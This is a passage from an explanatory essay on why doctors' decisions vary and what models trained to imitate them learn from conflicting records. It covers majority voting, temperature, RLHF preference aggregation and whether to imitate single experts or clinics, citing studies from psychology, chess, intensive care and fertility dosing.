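where each kind of noise is measured as a standard deviation, the typical distance from the average. With level noise of 10 units, pattern noise of 20 and occasion noise of 20, total noise is 30. Getting every doctor to prescribe the same average dose would remove all the level noise, yet the total would fall only to about 28. The largest components dominate, so it pays to know which they are. Dlugos and colleagues (2025), in a review that Borgohain and Mariathas cite, found pattern noise in 7 of 14 studies of medical decisions.

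Calling differences between doctors "noise" assumes that they are errors, much as calling them "unwarranted" does. A doctor who prescribes unusually for one type of patient may have treated hundreds of them and learned something that colleagues have not. This difference would still count as pattern noise in the calculation, but training a model to ignore it would be a mistake.

### Skill, thresholds and beliefs

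Doctors can make different decisions because they judge the facts differently, or because they agree on the facts but have different thresholds for acting. For example, two doctors might estimate the same risk of serious infection for every patient, but one gives antibiotics when the risk is above 10% and the other when it is above 20%. They would disagree only about patients whose risk is between 10% and 20%.

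Suppose that out of 100 patients, 60 have a risk below 10%, 25 between 10% and 20%, and 15 above 20%. The first doctor treats 40 patients and the second treats 15. They agree on 75, and kappa is about 0.42. That looks like mediocre agreement, even though the doctors agree completely about how likely each patient is to have the infection.

A simple model shows where such a threshold comes from. Let *p* be the probability that the patient has the infection, *B* the benefit of treating someone who has it, and *H* the harm of treating someone who does not. Treatment is worthwhile on average if

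*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *H*

which means treating whenever *p* is greater than *H* / (*B* + *H*). A threshold of 10% fits a doctor for whom the benefit is nine times as large as the harm. At 20%, it is four times as large. The gap may reflect different ethical priorities, but it may also be factual, since one of the doctors could simply be wrong about how well the antibiotic works.

A third doctor also treats above 10% but is worse at estimating risk. If a patient's true risk is 15% but this doctor estimates it at 5%, the patient goes home without antibiotics. The second doctor would estimate the risk correctly and also send the patient home, so the recorded decision would be the same.

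Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2022) separated skill from thresholds in data on American radiologists who read chest X-rays for pneumonia. Patients went to whichever radiologist was available, so the radiologists saw similar patients on average. Those who diagnosed pneumonia more often also tended to miss more cases. If the radiologists had differed only in their thresholds, those who diagnosed it more often would have missed fewer, so some must have been better than others at telling who had pneumonia.

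A radiologist's skill also affects what threshold they should use. Missing pneumonia is usually worse than diagnosing it in someone who does not have it, so a radiologist who is less sure what an image shows has good reason to diagnose at a lower level of suspicion. Making everyone use the same threshold would not change the difference in skill, and could lead the less skilled radiologists to miss more cases.

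Doctors also disagree because they hold different beliefs about treatment. Cutler and colleagues (2019) asked American doctors and patients about hypothetical cases and compared their answers with regional spending by Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people. Doctors' beliefs explained far more of the regional differences in spending than patients' preferences did, and some of those beliefs had no support in clinical evidence. In the simple model above, a doctor who overestimates *B* will treat too many people even if they estimate every patient's risk correctly.

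Wennberg attributed the variation to professional uncertainty. Where evidence is weak, doctors rely on their own judgment, and their judgments differ. New Zealand's Health Quality & Safety Commission, in its *Variation literature review and discussion* (2014), doubts that one explanation is enough. It regards any clinician's behaviour as a mixture of the factors researchers have proposed, including concern for the patient and the desire for income. It also warns that the choice of explanation matters because people use it to justify policy. For example, training may help if the cause is poor skill, but there may be nothing to fix if doctors are following their patients' different wishes.

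### What doctors disagree about on HealthBench

The most detailed recent breakdown of medical disagreement comes from HealthBench, the OpenAI benchmark whose gradings Kaul and Khurshid re-examined. For each grading, a doctor read a conversation and an AI model's answer, then decided whether the answer met one criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 of these yes-or-no judgments, which 186 doctors made on 29,511 cases. Usually two doctors judged each case, and they disagreed in 22.5% of cases.

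Borgohain and Mariathas found that differences in how strict the doctors were, which *Noise* calls level noise, accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in their judgments. Another 15.8% arose because some criteria are harder to meet than others. Neither factor explained the remaining 81.8%. When the researchers removed the votes of the seven most unusual graders, the rate of disagreement fell by just 0.06 percentage points.

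The 81.8% includes ordinary differences between good and bad answers, not just the pattern noise and occasion noise they describe, because their statistical model has no separate term for the answer being judged. With two doctors and a yes-or-no judgment, the variance due to disagreement is half the disagreement rate, or about 0.11. The total variance was 0.18, so by this rough calculation disagreement accounts for about 60% of the variation, and around 20 of the 81.8 points probably reflect real differences in the answers. The finding about strictness still holds, because 2.4% is also a small part of 60%.

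The doctors' disagreements were hard to predict. Disagreement did not differ reliably between medical specialties. The criterion explained 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in whether doctors disagreed. A predictor based on features such as answer length did only slightly better than chance, and one based on the meaning of the text did no better than chance.

Missing information was one of the few things that did affect how often doctors disagreed. A separate group of doctors had already labelled the type of uncertainty in 8,526 of the conversations. Doctors disagreed in 13.2% of cases with no uncertainty and in 28.0% of cases where a further question could have settled something missing or unclear, which makes the odds of disagreement 2.55 times as high. When the only uncertainty was genuine medical ambiguity, they disagreed 13.4% of the time, almost the same as with no uncertainty.

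These doctors were judging answers rather than choosing treatments, so the results don't show that doctors agree about medically ambiguous cases as long as they have the facts. Two of them could agree that an answer was right to describe the evidence as mixed, and then treat the patient differently. In fact, disagreement was lowest (19.2%) for the group of criteria about how answers express uncertainty. The labels for missing information also explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so most of it remains unexplained.

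Even so, the result matters for models trained on health records. A doctor who meets the patient can ask questions, while the model has only what someone wrote down and the developers kept. If missing facts make doctors disagree more, some of the apparent inconsistency in a dataset may come from details that the original doctors had and the model does not.

### When experts disagree with themselves

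No doctor in the HealthBench data judged the same case twice, so Borgohain and Mariathas could not separate occasion noise from pattern noise. To separate them, researchers have to ask the same expert to judge the same case more than once.

Jackson and colleagues (2017) had breast pathologists diagnose the same biopsies twice. According to Borgohain and Mariathas, pathologists who looked at a biopsy with atypia a second time gave the same diagnosis only 53% of the time, not much higher than the 48% agreement with the reference diagnosis in the study by Elmore and colleagues. The two figures measure different things, but together they suggest that much of the disagreement about atypia may come from individual pathologists being unsure rather than from settled differences of opinion. Borgohain and Mariathas think this inconsistency, called occasion noise, could also make up 20% to 40% of the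 unexplained variation in HealthBench, though this is a guess based on one difficult diagnosis in another field.

Outside medicine, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, tried to train models to score business proposals the way individual experts did. The nine experts worked in language technology and IT, and they rated AI-generated proposals on qualities such as innovativeness and market size. When they rated some of the proposals again about three months later, only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, while 37.5% rose by one point and 25% fell by one point.

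This is thin evidence. Lin and colleagues do not say how many scores there were, and there may have been as few as eight, since all three percentages are multiples of one eighth. No score moved by more than one point. Judging the market for an invention is also more subjective than most clinical decisions.

Some of the change may not have been noise either. Lin and colleagues suggest that experts adjust their standards as they gain experience. A doctor who stops prescribing a drug after reading a new trial is also inconsistent over time, but for good reason. In records covering several years, that doctor's earlier and later decisions would both count as ground truth.

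## What does a model learn from decisions that conflict?

When doctors treat similar patients differently, a model trained to imitate them learns how often they chose each treatment. Developers decide how to turn those frequencies into a single answer, and their method determines whether the model ever recommends the less common treatments. The model's answer may be better or worse than the doctors' own, depending on why they differed.

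### A mixture of habits

Suppose 100 patients look identical in the data, and their doctors chose surgery for 55 and medication for 45. If the model gives surgery a probability of *p*, imitation training maximises 55 log *p* + 45 log(1 − *p*), which is highest when *p* = 0.55. With enough data and a flexible enough model, the model's probabilities converge to the frequencies in the records.

Several clinicians produced those frequencies, so the result is a weighted average of their habits:

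P(a | x) = Σₖ wₖ(x) Pₖ(a | x)

Here x is the patient as described in the data, a is a treatment, Pₖ(a | x) is how often clinician k chooses that treatment for such patients, and wₖ(x) is the share of such patients clinician k treated. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) uses a version in which every expert has equal weight. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lets the weights vary with the case.

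Suppose one doctor treats 60% of these patients and operates on 90% of them, while a second treats the other 40% and operates on 20%. The model learns a probability of 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 62%. Neither doctor operates at close to that rate, and a single undecided doctor who operated on 62% of the patients would have produced the same data. The model also weights doctors by how many patients they treat, regardless of skill, so a doctor who treats twice as many has twice the influence.

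### From 55–45 to 100–0

A model that has learned a 55 to 45 split still has to recommend something. It could pick at random in those proportions, but developers often have it give the most likely answer, in which case it recommends surgery for all 100 patients. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the model favors the most likely answer. At a temperature of 1, the model samples from the probabilities it learned, and as the temperature approaches 0, it almost always gives the most likely answer.

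Scoring a model by how often it matches the record favours always giving the most common answer. Choosing surgery at random 55% of the time would match the record 50.5% of the time (0.55² + 0.45²), while recommending surgery every time would match 55%. No model can do better than 55% on these patients, because nothing in its input predicts which decision was recorded.

Reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for an exact match also teaches the model to always give the majority recommendation. If 55% of experts recommend surgery and the model recommends it with probability *q*, its average reward is 0.55*q* + 0.45(1 − *q*), which is highest when *q* = 1. Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the imitation model, which preserves some of the spread. In the standard formula, the best policy multiplies the imitation model's probability for each recommendation by e^(that recommendation's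 average reward / penalty weight) and rescales. With a penalty weight of 0.1, a 55 to 45 split becomes about 77 to 23. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) found that current language models usually repeat the same recommendation even on cases that divide physicians.

### Doses that no doctor gave

When the decision is a number, a model can also learn to predict a value between the doctors' choices. Suppose half the doctors start a certain kind of patient on 150 IU of gonadotropin and half on 225 IU. If developers train the model to minimize the squared error of its predicted dose, the best prediction is the average, 187.5 IU.

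The dose reward that Liu and colleagues used, which gives 1 point within 25 IU of the recorded dose and 0.5 within 50 IU, is highest at 175 and 200, two doses that no doctor gave. A model that always answers 150 scores 1 for half the patients and 0 for the rest, an average of 0.5, and so does one that always answers 225. But 175 is 25 IU from one dose and 50 IU from the other, so it averages 0.75, as does 200 by symmetry. The exact midpoint averages only 0.5 because it is more than 25 IU from both doses.

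A compromise dose may do no harm, and might even be sensible, if the doctors simply have different habits. But suppose half of these patients had responded too strongly in an earlier cycle, their doctors gave 150 IU for that reason, and the data don't include that earlier response. A dose of 175 or 200 IU then suits neither group exactly.

Adding up separate rewards can also produce a plan that nobody chose. Suppose 40% of doctors combine a long regimen with 150 IU, 30% combine an antagonist regimen with 300 IU, and 30% combine a short regimen with 300 IU. The most common regimen is the long one, and the most common dose is 300 IU. If matching a doctor's regimen earns 0.3 and matching the dose earns 0.2, the long regimen with 300 IU earns 0.24 on average, more than any of the three plans the doctors chose.

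### Models of judges

*Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025), a survey of the field, notes that developers generally don't intend an imitator to outperform its expert. Psychologists discovered decades ago that imitators sometimes outperform the experts they imitate.

*Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) reanalysed the judgments of 29 clinical psychologists on 861 psychiatric patients. The psychologists saw only each patient's scores on the 11 scales of a personality questionnaire, and rated how likely the patient was to be psychotic rather than neurotic. For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a weighted sum of the 11 scores to predict that psychologist's ratings, without using the patients' actual diagnoses.

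Even so, 86% of the models predicted the diagnoses better than the psychologist they imitated. The average correlation with the diagnosis was 0.28 for the psychologists and 0.31 for their models. The advantage mostly held up on new patients. When Goldberg built each model from a tenth of the cases and tested it on the rest, the model still predicted better than the psychologist 72% of the time.

Goldberg argued that people apply their own rules inconsistently because they get bored, tired or distracted, and the model does not. By a rough calculation from the figures, a typical psychologist's rule would have achieved the model's 0.31 if applied with perfect consistency, but inconsistency lowered this to about 0.24. Judgments that the weighted sum could not capture, such as reactions to unusual combinations of scores, then raised it to 0.28. Imitation removed both the inconsistency and the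 extra insight, and in this task the inconsistency had the larger effect.

Averaging the ratings of all 29 psychologists worked better still, with a correlation of 0.35. A model fitted to that average scored slightly lower, at 0.33, because averaging had already removed most of the inconsistency.

In *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, Dawes found that weighted sums whose weights were random, except for having the right sign, predicted better than the judges and even better than the models of the judges. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* adds that equal weights also beat clinical intuition. So a model of an expert can predict better than the expert without capturing much of what is special about that expert. It may be enough to know which facts count for and against, and to combine them the same way every time.

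The advantage is also less certain in medicine than elsewhere. *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) combined 35 studies covering 52 tasks, from predicting bankruptcies to forecasting hail. The model beat the judge in 42 of the tasks and improved the correlation by 0.07 on average. The gain was 0.12 for novices but only 0.03 for experts, and it was zero across the 14 medical tasks. After correcting for measurement error in a smaller set of ten medical tasks, Kaufmann and Wittmann estimated a gain of 0.35. That estimate deserves caution because the correction turned almost no gain into a large one, and because it assumes perfect measurement, which no hospital has.

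### Majority votes

Imitating one expert can remove errors caused by that expert's inconsistency, and imitating several can also remove mistakes they do not share.

Suppose five experts each choose the better of two treatments 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The probability that at least three of them are right is

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.837

so the majority is right 83.7% of the time. A model that learns the mixture of these experts and always gives the likeliest answer is in effect taking this vote. If it samples from the mixture instead, it is right only 70% of the time, like picking one of the five at random.

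Zhang and colleagues proved that if all the experts see the same mix of cases, a model that reproduces their average cannot outperform the best of them, because its expected score is the average of theirs. Lowering the model's sampling temperature can make it outperform the best expert, an effect they called "transcendence".

They tested the idea in chess by training small models to predict moves in human games from an online server. One model saw only games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500. At a temperature close to zero, the first two played at about a 1500 level, clearly above anyone in their training data. When the 1000 model played its most likely move instead of sampling one, it chose the best move, as judged by a strong chess program, 29.6% of the time, up from 22.6%. Most of the benefit came from a few positions where many players blunder, but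 in different ways.

The third model did not surpass its players. Zhang and colleagues think this is because stronger players' moves vary less, which leaves fewer individual errors to cancel out. They caution that removing errors is different from finding solutions that no human expert could have devised.

A vote helps only if experts are right often enough. If each of the five experts were right 40% of the time, their majority would be right only 31.7% of the time. With many possible answers, a vote can help even when experts are right much less often. Abreu and colleagues trained a small language model on statements by 100 simulated experts, each of whom knew only 20% of the facts about a fictional world. The model answered over 80% of questions correctly, because the experts' wrong answers were spread over many possibilities while their right answers coincided. Doctors choosing between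 two or three treatments have far fewer ways to be wrong, so their mistakes are much more likely to coincide.

### Who treats which patients

The proof that an average cannot beat the best expert assumes that every expert sees the same mix of cases. Hospitals often refer patients to specialists, so even the plain mixture can do better than any one doctor.

Suppose two doctors each choose correctly for 90% of patients in their own specialty and 50% in the other's. If both kinds of patient are equally common, each doctor would be right 70% of the time across all of them. But if each treats 80% of the patients in their own specialty, their combined decisions are right for 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 82%. Abreu and colleagues derived the general condition for such a gain with two experts, which is that each must tend to see more of the cases they handle better than the other does. In their simulations,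 a model became almost perfectly accurate even though each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts, as long as there were enough experts and they mostly kept to their own subjects.

Another of their models correctly answered some questions that required combining facts from two experts, neither of whom could have answered alone. It was right 34% of the time, compared with 20% for a simple shortcut, and over 60% of the time when it wrote out the intermediate step. This is some evidence that a model trained to imitate experts can do more than follow the majority or the expert best suited to each question, though the facts were simple and the experts in this test made no mistakes.

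Referral can also make the model worse. If the sickest patients arrive at night, when the least experienced doctor is on duty, that doctor's decisions get more weight in the cases where skill matters most.

Developers could instead try to estimate how good each expert is. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) describes a method that does this for demonstrators of mixed ability. When their true expertise ranged from 0.1 to 0.9, its initial estimates were off by less than 0.004. When all the demonstrators were very poor (0.05 to 0.15), the error grew to about 0.1 for most tasks and the method mistook bad demonstrations for good ones, though a second stage of training largely corrected this. The researchers could check these estimates because they knew the true levels of expertise, which nobody knows when a treatment has no agreed right answer.

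### Errors that doctors share

A majority vote improves on a single expert mostly because the experts err independently. Suppose the five experts are again each right 70% of the time, but a false belief they learned in training makes them all wrong in 20% of cases. In the other 80%, each is right 87.5% of the time, independently of the others. The majority is then right in 98.4% of those cases, but in only 78.7% of all cases. Adding more experts who share the false belief cannot raise this above 80%.

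Goldberg quoted a warning from a 1965 book by Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser that if judges have common misconceptions about what a piece of information is worth, a model of those judges will weight it wrongly too.

The old theory about infected tonsils was a shared error of this kind. Most of the eleven-year-olds in the New York study had already had their tonsils removed. If nothing in the data distinguished one child from another, a model trained on their records that always gave the most likely answer would have recommended surgery for every child, removing the disagreement but extending the shared error to all of them.

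### Reasons missing from the record

Some disagreement comes from information that the doctor had and the model lacks, rather than from individual or shared error. Suppose 100 patients have identical records, but 80 receive treatment A and 20 receive treatment B. This could have happened in at least two ways.

In the first case, A was best for every patient, but tired or distracted doctors chose B by mistake for 20 of them. A model that always recommends A corrects all 20 mistakes.

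In the second, 20 patients told their doctors something that nobody wrote down, such as that they could not return for the frequent scans A requires. B was right for them, and the doctors made no mistakes. The same model gives the wrong recommendation only to those 20 patients.

The two datasets are identical, so neither more data of the same kind nor a better training method can distinguish the two cases. This limits how far the evidence for imitation applies to health records, because a doctor at the bedside has many reasons for unusual choices that the record doesn't show. The experts behind that evidence had few or no such reasons, so treating their unusual choices as noise was mostly safe. Goldberg's psychologists saw the same 11 scores as the models. Most judges in the studies that Kaufmann and Wittmann combined worked from written profiles. In the chess games, the moves determine the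 position on the board.

### What preference training does with disagreement

Preference training has the same difficulty in another form. In the usual method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a reward model to many raters' comparisons. It gives each answer a score r, which then serves as the reward. The standard assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, is that

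P(rater prefers A to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

This gives each answer one score for everybody. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) examines what happens when raters actually want different things. It uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the model's input, including who the rater is, what the rater was asked to judge, and facts available to the rater but not to the model.

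They proved that, with unlimited data and all pairs compared equally often, the reward model ranks answers by their Borda count, an old voting rule that here means the average probability that an answer beats the others. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) illustrates the consequence with five people's favourite colours, and the same example can be adapted to treatments for a patient's back pain. Suppose three raters rank surgery first, physiotherapy second and painkillers third, while two rank physiotherapy first, painkillers second and surgery third. If each rater compares every pair, physiotherapy wins 7 times, surgery 6 times and painkillers twice. The reward model therefore ranks physiotherapy first, although a majority prefers surgery to either alternative. If painkillers were not an option, surgery would win by 3 to 2.

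*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes this as favouring a compromise that no group strongly objects to over an answer with narrower majority support. The rule counts only how often raters prefer an answer and ignores how much is at stake for them, which limits its appeal for medicine. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagined a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most users come from well-off families and would rather not read about grants for poorer students, so training teaches the chatbot to mention them less. If 80% of users lose 1 point of benefit from reading about the grants and 20% gain 10, mentioning them helps by 1.2 points on average, but users prefer the answer without them 80 to 20. Training could suppress a warning about a side effect that is dangerous for a few patients in the same way.

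They also proved that no algorithm can always fix this using comparisons alone, because comparisons do not measure the size of the benefit. The ranking matches the average benefit when hidden context behaves like ordinary noise, affecting every answer independently and to the same degree, but it may not when hidden context affects some answers more than others.

Raters can also exploit the rule. If the three who favour surgery claim that physiotherapy is their last choice, surgery wins with 6 points, against 5 for painkillers and 4 for physiotherapy.

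Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed having the reward model estimate a range of scores for each answer. They tried this on data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. In one version of the method, the answers explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% when the two were combined. Developers can take a drop like this as a sign that something is missing from the data, but they can't tell from it whether the missing information is a difference in raters' values or a fact about the case.

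*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) confirms that RLHF need not choose the answer that beats every other head to head, and shows that, when fully optimised, it can collapse to giving a single answer every time. However, *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) reports that Xiao and colleagues (2025) showed that RLHF does follow the majority if a single evaluator labels each comparison, and that Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) found a way to make it do so by reweighting the training. The effect of pooling therefore depends partly on how developers collect and weight the comparisons.

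Simplifying the reward model can cause a worse failure. A reward model that scores an answer by a weighted sum of its features can rank one answer above another even when every rater prefers the second. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) recounts the proof by Ge and colleagues (2024).

Developers also can't always sort the raters into groups afterwards. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a result by Qin and colleagues that identifying the different types of rater in a pool requires rankings of three or more answers, rather than comparisons of two. Health records contain one decision per patient, so they provide even less information about rater types.

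## Should the model imitate one expert or one centre?

A model that imitates one expert or one centre learns a policy that someone follows in practice. That policy can also suit the place where it developed, which a blend of many hospitals' habits may not. But choosing whom to imitate is hard, because there is rarely a reliable way to tell who makes the best decisions.

### The case for a single source

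One doctor's choices usually fit together, whereas a model trained on several doctors can end up combining one's regimen with another's dose.

The right decision can also depend on local conditions. Suppose one clinic can scan patients every other day during treatment and another only once a week. A higher starting dose may be reasonable at the first clinic, because its doctors would notice an excessive response in time to lower the dose, but it could be dangerous at the second.

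Equipment also shapes decisions, especially in radiotherapy, where planners must protect some organs at the expense of others. Norouzi Kandalan, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Dose Prediction with Deep Learning for Prostate Cancer Radiation Therapy*, found four planning styles at one large hospital in Dallas. One allowed more radiation to the tops of the thigh bones to spare the bladder and rectum. Another institution used different planning software, which produced distinctive spikes of low dose around the target. All the plans complied with clinical guidelines. The researchers argue that doctors can interpret a model's prediction more precisely when it follows the style they already use.

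Following one department's policy also makes it clearer who is responsible for the model's recommendations. The department can explain them and correct them when the policy changes, whereas nobody can do this for a model that follows the average of forty doctors' habits.

Doctors may also accept such a model more readily. In *PSA-Net*, Balagopal, Morgan and colleagues (2021) studied radiotherapy after prostate removal. There is no visible tumour left to outline, so doctors must judge which area might still contain cancer cells. In earlier work by the same group, doctors slightly preferred their own outlines to a model's, but clearly preferred the model's to their colleagues'.

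The new study covered 373 patients of four Dallas physicians who all used the same guideline. A neural network given only the scan and the outline identified the physician correctly 87% of the time, so the physicians had consistent styles. These styles may not be entirely the physicians' own, because trainees usually drew the outlines before the responsible physician corrected them.

Training on one physician alone worked less well than training on all of them, however. Balagopal and colleagues compared outlines using the Dice score, which runs from 0 for no overlap to 100 for a perfect match. Averaged over the four physicians, a model trained on everyone's patients scored about 85, while models trained on a single physician's patients scored about 80. A model trained on all the patients but with a separate output for each physician scored about 87. A developer who wants to imitate one expert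 may therefore do better by training on several experts' decisions and labelling each decision with the expert who made it.

Balagopal and colleagues also checked whether the physicians' styles affected patients. Among 199 patients, they found no statistically significant differences in cancer recurrence or severe side effects, and concluded that there was no compelling reason to make the physicians' styles uniform. But there were too few of these events to establish a difference or rule one out. The cancer marker had risen again in only 37 patients, and only five had severe digestive side effects. Four of those five had the same physician, who treated about a third of the patients.

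### Eleven consultants in Glasgow

If experts have distinct styles, the choice of expert affects what the model recommends. Sylolypavan and colleagues trained separate models on labels from 11 intensive-care consultants, all at one Glasgow hospital. Each consultant labelled the same 60 hourly patient records on a five-point scale from A (fairly stable) to E (severe cardiovascular instability). Each record contained only six facts, including heart rate, blood pressure and the doses of two drugs that support the circulation.

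On the Glasgow data, Fleiss' kappa was 0.383. The researchers also tested the models on 2,600 records from a hospital in Bern, Switzerland. Half came from the last hour before a patient left intensive care alive, and half from the last hour before a patient died there. On these records, Fleiss' kappa fell to 0.236. Cohen's kappa between pairs of models averaged 0.255 and ranged from −0.01 to 0.48.

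The models agreed less about the patients who were discharged (Fleiss' kappa 0.174) than about those who died (0.267). When the researchers used five hours of readings instead of one, with looser cut-offs, agreement rose to 0.294 for discharges and 0.579 for deaths. The researchers suggest that experts agree more about who is dying than about who can leave. This is plausible, but the consultants had rated only how ill each patient was. The researchers treated an A as a prediction of discharge within the hour and an E as a prediction of death, and the consultants had given few Es for the models to learn from.

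The differences would still matter in practice. The model of consultant C10 correctly identified the fewest discharges, while the models of C2 and C4 correctly identified the most. A hospital that used one of these models to help decide who could leave intensive care would also adopt that consultant's level of caution.

A common solution is to let the most senior expert settle disagreements. Sylolypavan and colleagues doubt that such a "super expert" always exists in acute care, but they could not test this directly because the labels were anonymous. They checked whether the consultants whose labels were easiest for a model to reproduce in Glasgow also had the most accurate models in Bern. The correlation was 0.51, which they considered weak.

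With only 11 consultants, that result is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from slightly below zero to about 0.85. In the five-hour version, the measured correlation was 0.64 or −0.51, depending on the cut-offs. We can also infer little about seniority from it, because a junior doctor with simple rules could be easier to reproduce than a senior one with subtle judgment. The researchers may well be right about super experts, but this result is weak evidence for their claim.

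They propose testing whether each expert's labels are learnable before pooling them. Developers would train a model on most of an expert's labels, see how well it predicts the rest, and leave out experts whose models score below a threshold. In Glasgow the scores ranged from 0.50 to 0.77. A model trained on the majority vote of the consultants with scores above 0.7 scored 0.438 in Bern, compared with 0.254 for one trained on the majority vote of all 11.

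That is a large improvement, but from a very low base. The score is the share of correct answers, and half the Bern records came from patients about to be discharged. A model that always answered A would therefore have scored 0.5, which is higher than both scores.

Learnable labels are not necessarily good ones either. A model could perfectly predict the ratings of a consultant who rated every patient C, but a consultant who responds to unusual combinations of readings might seem inconsistent if the model has only 60 examples to learn from. Giving experts some cases twice, as Sylolypavan and colleagues plan to do, would test consistency more directly.

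The test also doesn't identify one expert to imitate. C2 and C8 were both highly learnable, but C2 rated 3.3% of the Glasgow records C, while C8 rated 36.7% C. The kappa between their models in Bern was only 0.27. The two consultants each seem to have applied a fairly stable standard, but their standards differed.

### One dosing rule in Beijing

A hospital that adopts a single standard should at least treat similar patients more alike. Xu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world implementation of AI-assisted starting gonadotropin dosing in routine ovarian stimulation*, report on a fertility centre in Beijing that introduced a tool to calculate the starting gonadotropin dose from facts such as the patient's age and hormone levels. The tool applies one policy to every patient, as a model of one doctor would, although it does not imitate a particular doctor.

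In late 2022, one group of clinicians used the tool and another relied on experience. Xu and colleagues matched 119 patients treated by the first group with 119 treated by the second, using body weight, ovarian reserve (an estimate of the remaining egg supply) and the brand of drug. The variance of the starting dose was 2.43 times lower with the tool. After adjustment for the main characteristics that determine the dose, the remaining standard deviation was 16 IU with the tool and 49 IU without it.

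This shows that care was more uniform where clinicians used the tool, which is unsurprising because they had instructions to follow its recommendation, rounded up to a dose the injection device could deliver. They did so in 102 of the 119 cycles.

It is much less clear whether patients benefited. Of the women in the group with the tool, 49.6% had a live birth, compared with 50.4% in the other group. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 13.5 percentage points worse with the tool to 11.9 points better. Pregnancy rates were 56.3% with the tool and 63.9% in the other group, with an interval from 20 points worse to 4.8 points better. These intervals are too wide to show that the two approaches are equivalent or that either is better.

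The comparison also mixes the effect of the tool with the effect of the clinicians. No clinician in the study worked both with and without the tool, and the two groups are thought to differ in experience, but nobody measured it. If the clinicians who used the tool were less experienced, it might have helped them match their colleagues' birth rate, or it might equally have made no difference. Xu and colleagues say their study cannot separate these possibilities, and call for a trial that varies the use of the tool among clinicians with similar experience.

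The tool's users also gave higher doses, with a median of 225 IU against 175 IU for the other clinicians. Xu and colleagues calculated what the tool would have recommended for the other group, and the average recommendation was about 216 IU in both groups. The tool's users gave 10.5 IU more than recommended on average, largely because of the rounding rule. The other clinicians, who never saw the recommendation, gave 16.9 IU less.

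The study shows a risk of standardising, although it can't establish which doses were better. A doctor who habitually rounds up gives extra drug only to their own patients, but if a shared tool comes with an instruction to round up, almost every patient gets extra. Xu and colleagues recommend rounding to the nearest available dose instead, and recalibrating the tool against patient outcomes before wider use.

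### Choosing clinicians by their results

A developer could look for the clinicians whose patients do best and imitate them, rather than everyone who works at a hospital. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2018) looked for such clinicians in records from a large American teaching hospital. For each of 1,822 clinicians, they compared the 30-day death rate among the clinician's patients with the rate expected for those patients. This gave them a low-mortality group of 397 clinicians and a high-mortality group of 110.

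They then trained models to suggest orders, such as tests and drugs, for newly admitted patients. One model learned from 1,046 patients of the low-mortality clinicians, and another from 5,230 patients of clinicians of all kinds. They scored the suggestions by AUROC, which here is the chance that a model ranks an order on the reference list above one that is not on it.

The model trained on all the clinicians scored between 0.86 and 0.91 against clinical guidelines for six common diagnoses, and the model trained on the low-mortality clinicians scored between 0.79 and 0.84. Guidelines might favour conventional practice, so the researchers also judged the models against the orders for patients who had done better than expected. The model trained on all the clinicians again scored higher, 0.91 to 0.87. Both models did better than the standard order lists hospital staff had written by hand.

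The low-mortality clinicians may still have been better than the rest. The model trained on everyone had five times as many patients to learn from, which may account for much of its advantage. Wang, Chen and colleagues describe a trade-off in which a selected group may set a better example, but its smaller dataset makes the model's estimates less reliable. In their data, the drawbacks of selection outweighed the benefits.

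Selecting experts by their results also works only if better results reflect greater skill. Suppose 20 doctors are equally good, each treats 100 patients, and every patient has a 25% chance of success. By luck alone, the doctor with the best results would typically have a success rate of about 33%. A developer who imitated only that doctor would discard 95% of the data and gain nothing.

Clinics treat more patients than individual experts do, but they are still hard to rank. Marshall and Spiegelhalter, in *Reliability of league tables of in vitro fertilisation clinics*, analysed live birth rates at 52 British clinics in 1994–95. They found substantial differences between clinics but great uncertainty about their ranks. They also point out that small clinics are especially likely to get undeserved credit or blame.

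A centre's results can also change quickly. *In Vitro fertilization (IVF) treatments in Maccabi Healthcare Services 2007-2014* gives live birth rates for Israeli centres. At one centre with fewer than 200 treatments a year, the rate fell from 21.8% in 2011 to 11.4% in 2013. At another with almost 2,000 a year, it stayed between 18.0% and 19.8% from 2011 to 2014. In 2011 the small centre would have looked like the better one to imitate.

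The best and worst clinics can sometimes be told apart. Roozenbeek, Eijkemans and Steyerberg (2009), in *Incorporating natural variation into IVF clinic league tables*, compared 13 clinics with pregnancy rates from 14.8% to 32.4%. They calculated expected ranks, which move towards the middle when a clinic's position is uncertain. The top clinic had an expected rank of 1.4 and the bottom one 11.9, so chance is a poor explanation for the gap between them. The clinics in seventh, eighth and ninth place had expected ranks of 8.1, 8.5 and 8.7, so choosing between them is almost arbitrary.

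A clinic can have reliably better results without making better decisions. It may accept patients with a better chance of pregnancy or have a better laboratory. Copying its doctors' choices of regimen and dose would not transfer either advantage.

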